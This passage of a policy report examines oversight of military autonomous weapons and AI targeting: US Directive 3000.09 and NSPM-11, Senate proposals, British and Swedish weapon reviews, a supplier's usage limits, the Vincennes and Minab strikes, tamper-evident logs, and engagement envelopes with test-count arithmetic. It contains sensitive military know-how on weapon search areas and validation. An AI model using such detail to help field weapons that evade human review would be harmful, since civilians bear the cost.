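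Officials may have finished an update without publishing it, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. But the 2024 act would still require them to brief Congress on the changes. Until they publish a new text, outsiders can judge the Pentagon's conduct only against the 2023 version.

NSPM-11 gives little detail about what the update will change. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. The memorandum does not specify whether a review by three senior officials is an unnecessary barrier. The update may also need to cover the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review, and Vincent reports that the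 Pentagon wants the new command to have powers like those of a service.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) argued that weakening the reviews would endanger American troops and civilians in the countries that host them. He warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people, so that the host government would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked what safeguards there were against this, and whether allies received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

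Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about possible changes to the directive, because the military could be trusted to care about the reliability of the weapons it deploys. But soldiers have more reason to reject a gun that might shoot them than to notice one that sometimes hits a fishing boat, so his reassurance addresses only half of Gallego's letter.

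Annual revision seems right for a technology that changes this fast. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that new inventions could make a policy obsolete within six months. Annual revision does add a small task for record-keepers, who will have to note which version of the directive reviewers applied to each weapon.

### The Senate committee's proposal

On 10 June 2026, five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. The vote was 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). The provisions on autonomous weapons came mostly from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the basic text (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

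The draft would turn the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by issuing a new directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft otherwise supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to use them to full advantage.

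Two of the provisions concern records. The Pentagon would have to keep a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help prevent each base from having to discover the same fault separately. Weapons would also have to record their "target selection data and logic". This is easy for a weapon with written rules. For a trained classifier, the sensible interpretation would be to record the camera image, the score, the threshold and the exact version of the weights.

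Liang presents the list of required features as an attempt to explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, while NOTUS finds that the bill still fails to define the phrase. NOTUS's reading is more convincing. A stop button and a clear display make judgment possible, but a weapon could have every listed feature and still leave its operator too little time to exercise judgment.

There is also some doubt about who would do the work. The draft assigns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that weapons perform as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

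The House committee's version was less detailed. It told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left the details to the department. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December 2026, when it was still a bill and not law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, and another on autonomy in uncrewed ships. Its titles on procurement and on research and testing do not include the Senate committee's framework. That is weak evidence that negotiators dropped it, since the framework could be in a later title, where the 2026 act put its rules on waivers and AI assessments. For now, the framework is best treated as a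 committee's proposal.

### Britain, Sweden and the legal review

The British directive JSP 936 applies to AI in weapons and elsewhere, while the American directive applies to weapons with autonomous functions, even if they don't use AI. A gun that follows hand-written rules is therefore covered only by the American directive. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters is covered by JSP 936, but may not be covered by the American directive because it is not itself a weapon. The British approach has an advantage because so much target selection is moving into such software.

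The two policies also differ in who must approve a weapon. American officials look at the weapon's category, and the airfield guns would avoid senior review because they defend a base. British officials rate the ethical risk that remains after precautions, and a road and a village within range ought to raise the rating and send the decision to someone more senior. The British principle seems better, but it relies on an honest rating, and a team in a hurry has a reason to rate its own risks low. JSP 936 is also much more specific about data, retraining and the link from requirements to tests. Like the American directive, it is internal policy, and it gives people outside government no right to see the results.

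Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a method, a reviewing body or a written record for this legal review, and only a minority of parties are known to have a regular procedure. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence have reviewed weapons for all three services at several stages of each purchase. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its policy requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when a service modifies one.

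Sweden has had a standing review body since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Its members include lawyers, officers and experts in medicine and weapons technology. If they find a problem, they can urge the agency buying the weapon to change the design, consider an alternative or limit how the forces use it. An engineer on the panel is particularly useful when the weapon relies on a trained model, because a lawyer alone may not notice which conditions the tests left out.

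These procedures were developed for weapons that stay the same after purchase. Unlike a review of a new bullet, which still holds ten years later, a review of one version of a model's weights may not hold for the next. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not settle whether retraining creates one. The American wording on modifications is better here, though someone still has to decide that a new weights file counts as a modification and send it to the lawyers. Governments also rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually have to trust that the lawyers saw the right version and the failed tests.

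### Limits written by suppliers

Like governments, AI companies have set limits, usually through terms of use that forbid customers to use a model for certain purposes. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply chain risk.

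NSPM-11 followed in June. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) interprets it as an attempt to prevent another such conflict. Contracts must now ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

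The Pentagon's position is that decisions to use force should rest with people who are accountable for them. The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither has much power over a company's terms of use. Another argument is practical, since a headquarters using models from five suppliers, each with different forbidden uses, might discover during an operation that one of the models has stopped working. In a paper about software rather than this dispute, CSIS also argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect it from the decisions of chief executives.

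Anthropic's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models are not reliable enough for them. A supplier is well placed to know this because its engineers have seen failures that the customer has not. The company also had reason to think that "any lawful use" offered little protection. Directive 3000.09 is policy, so a use that breaks it can still be lawful, and the department that wants the weapon can rewrite the directive or waive its reviews. The law of armed conflict would still forbid an indiscriminate weapon, but the department's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate.

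Each side is partly right, because Anthropic's two limits differ in kind. The surveillance limit is a view about what a government should do to its citizens, and it is fair to ask why a company should settle that for a whole country. The limit on autonomous weapons is largely a claim about whether the product works. If the maker of the airfield guns wrote "do not use in fog", few people would accuse it of taking over the government's authority. The air force might overrule the warning after its own tests in fog, but demanding that the manufacturer delete it would be reckless.

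A development record could include such warnings without giving the supplier a veto. The supplier would have to disclose the conditions in which it thinks the model is unreliable, with its evidence, and an officer who used the model in those conditions would have to sign for the decision and explain it. NSPM-11 helps by requiring approval for material changes, so a supplier cannot quietly install new weights. But it also removes a safeguard, because the manufacturer could no longer switch off the guns itself if it discovered that weights 7 mistake banking helicopters for drones. It could only warn the air force, so the contract should require it to do so immediately.

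Congress could narrow the dispute by changing what is lawful. If the Senate committee's framework became law, using a weapon that had skipped a required review would be illegal, so a supplier that agreed to "any lawful use" would not be agreeing to the use of such a weapon. Horowitz similarly suggested to NOTUS that Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

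## What a record can prove after an incident, and to whom

When a weapon kills the wrong people, those who fired it are usually the first to read its records. How much the records can prove after that depends on what someone thought to record and who else is allowed to read them.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. Several of the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards their ship.

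The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, recorded its own data. Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty played back the tapes and found that the airliner had climbed steadily and was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. Crew members were then reporting it below 8,000 feet, descending and gaining speed. The crew had also reported a military identification code, but the tapes showed only a civilian one from that aircraft.

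The data therefore established where the airliner was, how it was moving and what code it was sending. They also showed that the radar had measured its height correctly. They did not show why people with correct numbers in front of them called out wrong ones. Fogarty's team blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Later analysts pointed to the software, which had given the airliner a new track number during the flight. The old number had passed to another aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked it up would have read out the wrong height. The crew are mostly to blame in the first account, and the designers in the second. To choose between them, investigators would need to know what each screen displayed and what people said to one another, second by second.

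No tape could show whether the captain, who had heard reports of a diving fighter, was right to fire. American officials first placed the ship in international waters, though the Navy presumably had its position all along. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, did not acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that engineers could trace Aegis's behaviour after an accident because it ran on written rules. But most of the remaining dispute over the Vincennes concerned the crew and how the software presented correct data to them, so readable code would have helped less than one might expect.

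### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

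The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. According to Just Security, the school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had a website.

Outsiders established all of that without the Pentagon's files. Senior American officials have also said that the campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence and helps choose targets and weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the school (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

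Much of the rest comes from anonymous officials, who say the target data still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders had for the sake of "expediency" bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

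Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The site went into the program with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why.

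Other officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the mistake probably reflected ordinary human error and not new technology, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agreed. The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because trusting a program to make a check that it never makes is a human error, but one that the program's designers or the people who trained its users might have foreseen.

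Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude model at the time, but accounts of what Claude did differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

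The strike used AI-assisted targeting, but nobody has shown that it involved an autonomous weapon. By every account so far, software helped rank the site, commanders approved the strike, and the missile hit its intended target.

### Which records would settle it

Faulty intelligence, human error or a software fault could explain the incident. Several offices probably hold the files needed to distinguish between these explanations.

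| Question | Record that would answer it | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the 2019 correction ever reach the target database? | The entry's edit history, the analyst's remark and a list of who opened it | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Did anyone see a warning that the data were old? | A log of what each screen displayed before approval and who dismissed it | Central Command |
| Did anyone order the optional check on the intelligence behind the target? | The request for the check, or a numbered series of requests without one for this site | Central Command |
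| Did Maven leave out a warning that was in its inputs? | The inputs, the ranking and the exact software version from February | Central Command and Palantir |
| Was Maven meant to flag stale records at all? | The requirements, test reports and users' training material | Pentagon programme office and Palantir |

If the correction never reached the database and no warning appeared anywhere, faulty intelligence explains most of what happened. If commanders saw a warning and dismissed it, they knowingly took a risk, which is more serious than an error. If the data contained a warning but Maven did not show it to users, the software failed.

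CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's describe users waiting for Maven to warn them. Both accounts could be true if, for example, the warnings were in one database and the planners looked only at Maven's screen. The screen log and Maven's inputs would show whether that happened.

The requirements and training material belong to the development record. If the Pentagon never asked for a flag on stale data, Maven may have worked as specified, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the requirements or let users believe the flag existed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them.

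Palantir's new feature also makes it urgent to keep the old software, because an investigator who ran February's inputs through today's Maven might see a warning that nobody could have seen in February.

### Who may see the record

The operator's own command sees the most evidence and has the most to lose. Central Command commissioned the Minab inquiry from a general outside the command, who reportedly submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. One of Cohen's sources complained that the command had "locked down" the investigation, letting only a handful of officers read interviews that might help commanders still bombing Iran avoid the same mistake. The command had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, when analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An American official gave a more favorable explanation, saying that the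 independent inquiry replaced that assessment and took longer because the failures went back years. Even a command with every classified file may lack the supplier's source code, because the Lieber Institute's point about proprietary algorithms applies to investigators as well as to legal reviewers.

An inspector general is more independent and can read secret material. But American law lets the defense secretary stop the department's inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, such as operational plans, on national security grounds. Congress then receives notice of the intervention, but not the evidence. An inspector general can obtain a supplier's documents by subpoena if the supplier kept them.

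A legislature should come next, and Congress has been asking about Minab since March. In June senators tried to withhold travel money from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until the Pentagon submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July Democratic senators gave the administration a week to disclose the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October House members complained in a letter that the Pentagon had still neither accepted responsibility nor released anything (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026).

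The obstacle was probably political. A letter from members of the minority party has no legal force, while a committee's majority can issue a subpoena. Secrecy is a poor explanation, because congressional committees routinely handle classified documents and the senators had asked for an unclassified account. Trade secrets matter less here, although a company's confidentiality claim may limit what members can repeat in public.

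Courts have strong powers to demand evidence, but cases brought by victims of war rarely get far enough for courts to use them. After the loss of Flight 655, families sued the American government and companies that had built Aegis. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because American law shields the government from claims over combat. Iran's case at the International Court of Justice ended in a 1996 settlement, in which the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Neither court ruled on why the ship's crew misreported the airliner's altitude. If a case does go ahead, the government can ask the judge to exclude state secrets altogether. A supplier usually gets less protection, because a judge can let an expert examine its source code under a confidentiality order.

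An ally will often get only a summary of the record. Suppose the air force's gun at the hypothetical airfield wounded one of Country B's soldiers. Country B would want the camera images and the model weights, but the images might reveal the range of Country A's sensors, and Country A's licence might forbid it to share the weights.

A rival gets least, for a good reason. Anyone who read the test report on weights 8 would paint their drones white.

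Outsiders can reach a judgement without the files, though. In September a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. If the Pentagon's records contain evidence of careful verification, the United States has given up its best reply by withholding them.

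### Proving that nobody altered the file

Readers who do get access to the record, perhaps years later, will want to know whether anyone has altered it in the meantime. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, without making the record public.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and a changed file should give a different one. A toy version shows the idea. In the specimen record, the classifier scored 6 of 1,200 bird passes as drones. Multiply each digit by its position and add the results:

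6×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 0×4 + 0×5 = 14

Suppose an air force record contains the entry "6 of 1,250", whose digits add up to 14, and the air force gives that sum to the national audit office on 1 March. If an official later changes the 6 to a 2, the sum falls to 10 and no longer matches the auditor's copy. But the official could instead write "2 of 1,290", which also adds up to 14. A cryptographic function such as SHA-256, which produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits, prevents this in practice. Many files must share each hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an altered file whose hash matches the original's.

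On 1 March the air force computes the SHA-256 hash of the entire record, including the weights, and gives the hash to the audit office. After an accident in August, an investigator hashes the file that the air force hands over. If the two hashes match, the file is the one that existed in March. The hash reveals almost nothing about the record's contents, so Country B, or even a rival, could hold a copy of the hash. An outsider could work out a short entry by hashing likely guesses until one matched, so the air force should add a long random number to such an entry before hashing it.

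An operating log grows every day, so its hashes need to form a chain. Each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Changing entry 40 changes its hash and every hash after it. A log built this way is called tamper-evident because it reveals alterations but does not prevent them. The keeper of the log could still alter an entry and recompute the rest of the chain without being detected, unless someone outside already holds a later hash. If the gun's crew sent the latest hash to the audit office every night, only the current day's entries would be open to undetected changes.

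A matching hash does not show that the record was true or complete. If a tester saw 16 false alarms in February and wrote down 6, the file would still match its hash, and so would a file that left out the failed tests. The target entry for the school in Minab could have passed such a check every year because, by the officials' account, the problem was that nobody had changed it.

### From records to accountability

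People are accountable if they have to explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences. A record makes them accountable only if it contains the facts that matter and connects them to the decisions of particular people, and if someone independent reads it and is able and willing to act.

The facts are often on record. The Vincennes tapes contradicted the crew's reports, and the analyst's 2019 remark rules out the excuse that nobody could have known about the school. Trained models make the facts harder to record, and the Lieber Institute says developers struggle to produce auditable decision logs, especially when software changes often.

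An independent reader is harder to secure, as Congress has found. The military has disclosed much more quickly in earlier cases than it has over Minab. The Navy's report on Flight 655 was public, with deletions, within seven weeks. According to the Associated Press, the Pentagon took responsibility in less than a month when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Over Minab, Central Command cited the pending inquiry as early as March when it declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a part. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for months. This supports the objection that records protect institutions, because an organisation that can point to a thorough inquiry need not say what the inquiry found.

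Records that connect facts to people may also push blame down to the operator. A log can show which officer approved a target, and at what second, but it is much less likely to show the decisions that left that officer with too little time or help. Torpey relays that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such teams anywhere in the department reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that cuts there stopped work on updating the lists of places not to strike. If investigators have only the log, the officer who approved the target will look like the only cause.

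Suppliers' contracts can add to this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data, and people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data's quality. Within the government, the user is again the easiest person to identify. This is a reason to keep more than operating logs. A development record that names whoever wrote the requirements, waived a test or accepted a risk lets investigators look beyond the user. It should also cover staffing if the system's safety depends on a team of reviewers.

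Even a clear record may lead to no punishment. The Navy disciplined nobody over Flight 655 and later gave the captain a medal for his time in command. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over Kabul. A lack of punishment is not always wrong, since people can make honest mistakes in seven minutes. Crowe did recommend work on the Aegis displays after the shootdown. But Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would breach a legal duty. Consequences can also fall on the wrong people. Cohen recounts that the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job after the agency's assessment of an earlier attack on Iran contradicted the president. Analysts may write more cautiously as a result.

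Records make some excuses impossible and help engineers correct faults, which is reason enough to keep them. But they create accountability only if someone with power over the institution reads them. The draft treaty text on autonomous weapons includes a duty to investigate, but that duty would have made little difference at Minab, because the Pentagon did investigate. A legal deadline for giving the findings to Congress and the inspector general would have been more useful.

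## What an engagement envelope is

An engagement envelope should set out the conditions in which a weapon may fire by itself. A record can show after an incident that a gun fired at a gull in low sun, but someone should have decided beforehand whether the gun would be allowed to fire by itself in low sun. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds and heights at which it can fly safely. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers have all borrowed the word, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

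### Four meanings of "envelope"

A manufacturer who says the hangar gun has an envelope of two kilometres means its reach. A tester means the validated envelope, the conditions for which tests support the claim that the gun works as intended. A lawyer wants to know under what conditions the law would allow it to fire. A commander means the authorised envelope, the conditions under which they have permitted the gun to engage on a given mission.

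| Envelope | Who or what settles it | The hangar gun (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reach | The gun's design | Anything within 2 km, including the road and the fishing village |
| Validated | The test centre, for one version of the weights | Drones over the airfield in dry February weather, except in low sun, on weights 7 |
| Lawful | The law, as the government's lawyers interpret it | Enemy drones, if the attack would not cause excessive harm to civilians |
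| Authorised | The commander | Drones over the runway or the sea, today from 10:00 to 14:00, in supervised mode |

Confusing these meanings leads to different mistakes. An officer who mistakes reach for validation may switch the gun on in fog, even though it was not validated for fog. One who mistakes validation for lawfulness may overlook that a validated gun can accurately hit an unlawful target, such as a civilian bus. A crew that fires whenever the law allows may spoil a plan that depends on the guns staying silent.

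The lawful envelope is the hardest to define. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that some key aspects of the limits existing law places on autonomous weapons are still disputed or underexplored. Two governments may therefore define the envelope differently for the same gun, which becomes a problem when allies share a base.

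### The definition

An envelope is a set of situations. For this purpose, six entries describe a situation:

*s* = (target type, place, time, engagements so far, surroundings, human role)

For a jammer, the entry for place would need a range of frequencies beside it. Let *R* be the situations within the weapon's reach, *V* the validated ones, *L* the lawful ones and *A* the authorised ones. The rule for a sound envelope is

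*A* ⊆ *R* ∩ *V* ∩ *L*

A commander should permit the weapon to engage only where it can reach, where tests support its use and where the law allows it. One counterexample is enough to show that an envelope breaks this rule. Suppose the commander extends the gun's hours to 18:00 and rain is forecast for 16:00. Nobody has tested the gun in rain, so the commander has to exclude rain or switch the gun to approval mode when the rain starts.

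The envelope includes reach because if the commander assigns the gun a stretch of sky beyond its reach, say three kilometres away, other people will assume that someone is defending that stretch.

An engagement envelope needs to specify which combinations of values are permitted, not just the permitted values for each entry. For example, tests might support using the gun at dusk over land and at midday over the sea. An order that permits "midday or dusk, land or sea" also permits using it at dusk over the sea, which nobody has tested.

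US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 comes close to part of this rule. It requires the senior commanders who direct operations to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. That ties *A* to *V*, although the directive does not call for anyone to write either down as a set of conditions.

### The American clause on time and area

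The 2023 text of the directive also requires a weapon to complete engagements within a time, an area and any other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This requirement covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons exempt from the senior reviews, so an American version of the hangar gun would have to comply.

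The 2012 text limited only time, and the revision added geographic area. Scharre concludes from this that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The revision also softened the standard of proof for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new standard is more realistic, since no test can ensure how a trained model will behave, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The update that the White House ordered in June may change the wording again.

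Time and area have to be considered together because a target can move. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former deputy defense secretary Robert Work for CNAS, a Washington research centre, describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the 1980s. If the missile found no ship at the expected location, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 knots, that is about 600 square kilometres after 15 minutes and 2,400 after half an hour. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other ships the missile might meet.

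Another American weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition that could travel 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, scatters 40 submunitions that each pick out a vehicle, but they cover at most 15 acres, and LOCAAS could search an area more than 2,600 times as large.

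The clause contains no such numbers. The limit is whatever the commander intends, so a month-long search of a whole province could satisfy it. A literal reader could also read the clause as limiting the length of each engagement but not how long the weapon spends searching, since the hangar gun completes each engagement in seconds even if it stays switched on for weeks. Scharre's broader reading makes more sense of the text, and CNAS also treats the clause as a limit on searching. An order that states when the weapon must switch off would remove the doubt.

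An envelope can also help in cases the American categories don't clearly cover, such as Just Security's example of tanks that scatter before the drones arrive. The brigade commander could permit attacks on tanks within a four-kilometre square, for 30 minutes, up to the number the scouts counted. The drones would then have clear orders whether or not the scattered tanks still form a "specific target group". Just Security doubts that a boundary on the map is enough to preserve the human judgement behind the original order, and without other limits it probably isn't. The time limit and the count do much to preserve that judgement, because they tie the search to the formation the commander knew about.

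### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The most useful scheme for specifying an envelope comes from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The report sorts the measures that can make up for this into controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people supervise it. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva contains similar limits.

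Controls on the weapon restrict what it can target, where and when it can operate, and its effects, including the number and type of munitions it can release. They also include fail-safes that make it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or crosses a boundary. The target description needs particular care. "Tank" is safer than "vehicle" because civilians drive vehicles, and both are safer than any description of a person.

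Controls on the surroundings change the area around the weapon rather than the weapon itself. A navy can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. At the airfield, the air force could close the public road and ask the fishing boats to stay in harbour while the gun is in supervised mode. The commander would still have to check that the road was empty, because the legal duty stays with the commander even if someone ignores a warning sign.

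Controls through supervision let a person watch the weapon and stop it. They need a live picture, a working link and enough time. They also need enough people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke devised for uncrewed vehicles:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

If the hangar gun counts as one vehicle with one payload, it needs three people. A lone operator would have to watch the sky, the screen and the health of the machine at once.

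The three sets of controls can partly compensate for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the link to the operator, the commander should assume that supervision will fail and set a smaller area, a shorter time and a narrower target description. If civilians might enter the area, supervision matters more. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

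CNAS opposes compulsory supervision. It calculates that a CBU-105 would need 40 operators, each watching one submunition for a few seconds, and fears that such a rule would push commanders back to unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders. This argument is persuasive for a bomb that finishes its attack in seconds over a few acres, but weak for a weapon that searches for an hour. The LOCAAS decision suggests that the Pentagon recognized this difference.

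### How many tests an envelope needs

Each condition that a commander wants to include creates work for the testers. Suppose the air force wants to know that the gun's classifier will mistake fewer than 1 in 1,000 passing birds for drones. Each bird pass is a trial, and a score above the threshold is a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to make a clean run unlikely, with a chance of 5 per cent or less, if *p* is as high as 0.001:

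0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A run of 2,995 trials without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Weights 7 failed six times in 1,200 passes, which supports an upper bound of only about 1 in 100, far short of this standard. Even 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict, because if 500 gulls a day fly within range, a gun with that failure rate would shoot at one every two days on average.

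Those trials cover only one set of conditions. If the envelope includes three kinds of weather (clear, overcast and rain), four kinds of light (dawn, day, dusk and night) and two backgrounds (land and sea), there are 24 combinations. Giving each the same assurance would take 24 × 2,995 = 71,880 trials. At 1,200 bird passes a fortnight, the test centre would need well over two years to record them, while new weights arrive about every three months. The centre could replay old recordings through new weights, provided that nobody had used those recordings for training, but it would need new recordings if the camera changed.

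The 95 per cent confidence applies to each combination separately. To have that much confidence about all 24 at once, the testers could divide the 5 per cent risk of error by 24, which raises the total to about 148,000 trials. Requiring no failures can also reject good weapons. A classifier that failed once in 10,000 passes, ten times better than the air force asked for, would have less than 1 chance in 1,000 of passing all 71,880 trials. Allowing an occasional failure in exchange for more trials would be fairer. Allowing one failure per combination raises the number of trials each combination needs from 2,995 to about 4,740.

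All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the passes the gun will meet in use, the testers notice every failure, and the classifier stays the same throughout. Fifty gulls from one flock, filmed in the same minute, are closer to one trial than to fifty. The figures also depend on nobody choosing the cases deliberately. An enemy will study the classifier, so a low failure rate on ordinary drones is weak evidence about drones painted to fool it.

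Engineers need fewer tests for simpler machines because they can interpolate between results. If they test a pump at 10 and 30 degrees, they can work out how it will behave at 20. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office explains that interpolation depends on being able to describe a system's performance envelope, and that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input. A system that performs well by day and by night may therefore still perform badly at dusk.

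Simulation can help with part of the problem. It can produce thousands of gulls at dusk in the rain, cheaply and without waiting for the weather, which helps find failures and choose which real trials to run. It can also test the parts of the gun that follow written rules, such as the block on the road sector. But a hundred thousand gulls from the same graphics software mostly test the classifier on the way that software draws gulls. If the simulator leaves out the glare of wet concrete, more runs will not show how the classifier handles it. The air force could compare simulated and real results in, say, six of the 24 combinations. Close agreement would be a reason to trust the simulator in the other 18, though it would not give the same assurance as real trials there.

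The Pentagon's operational test office accepts that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test complex software and AI, and wants to also use digital models and data from throughout a weapon's development. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, a classifier could pass every trial involving birds, and the base could still lose its aircraft to drones that arrived ten at a time.

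Shrinking the envelope often requires less testing. If the air force limits supervised mode to dry daylight, only four combinations remain and the original calculation gives 11,980 trials. In other conditions the crew would use approval mode, which requires separate evidence that operators catch the classifier's mistakes.

### Stopping a weapon that leaves its envelope

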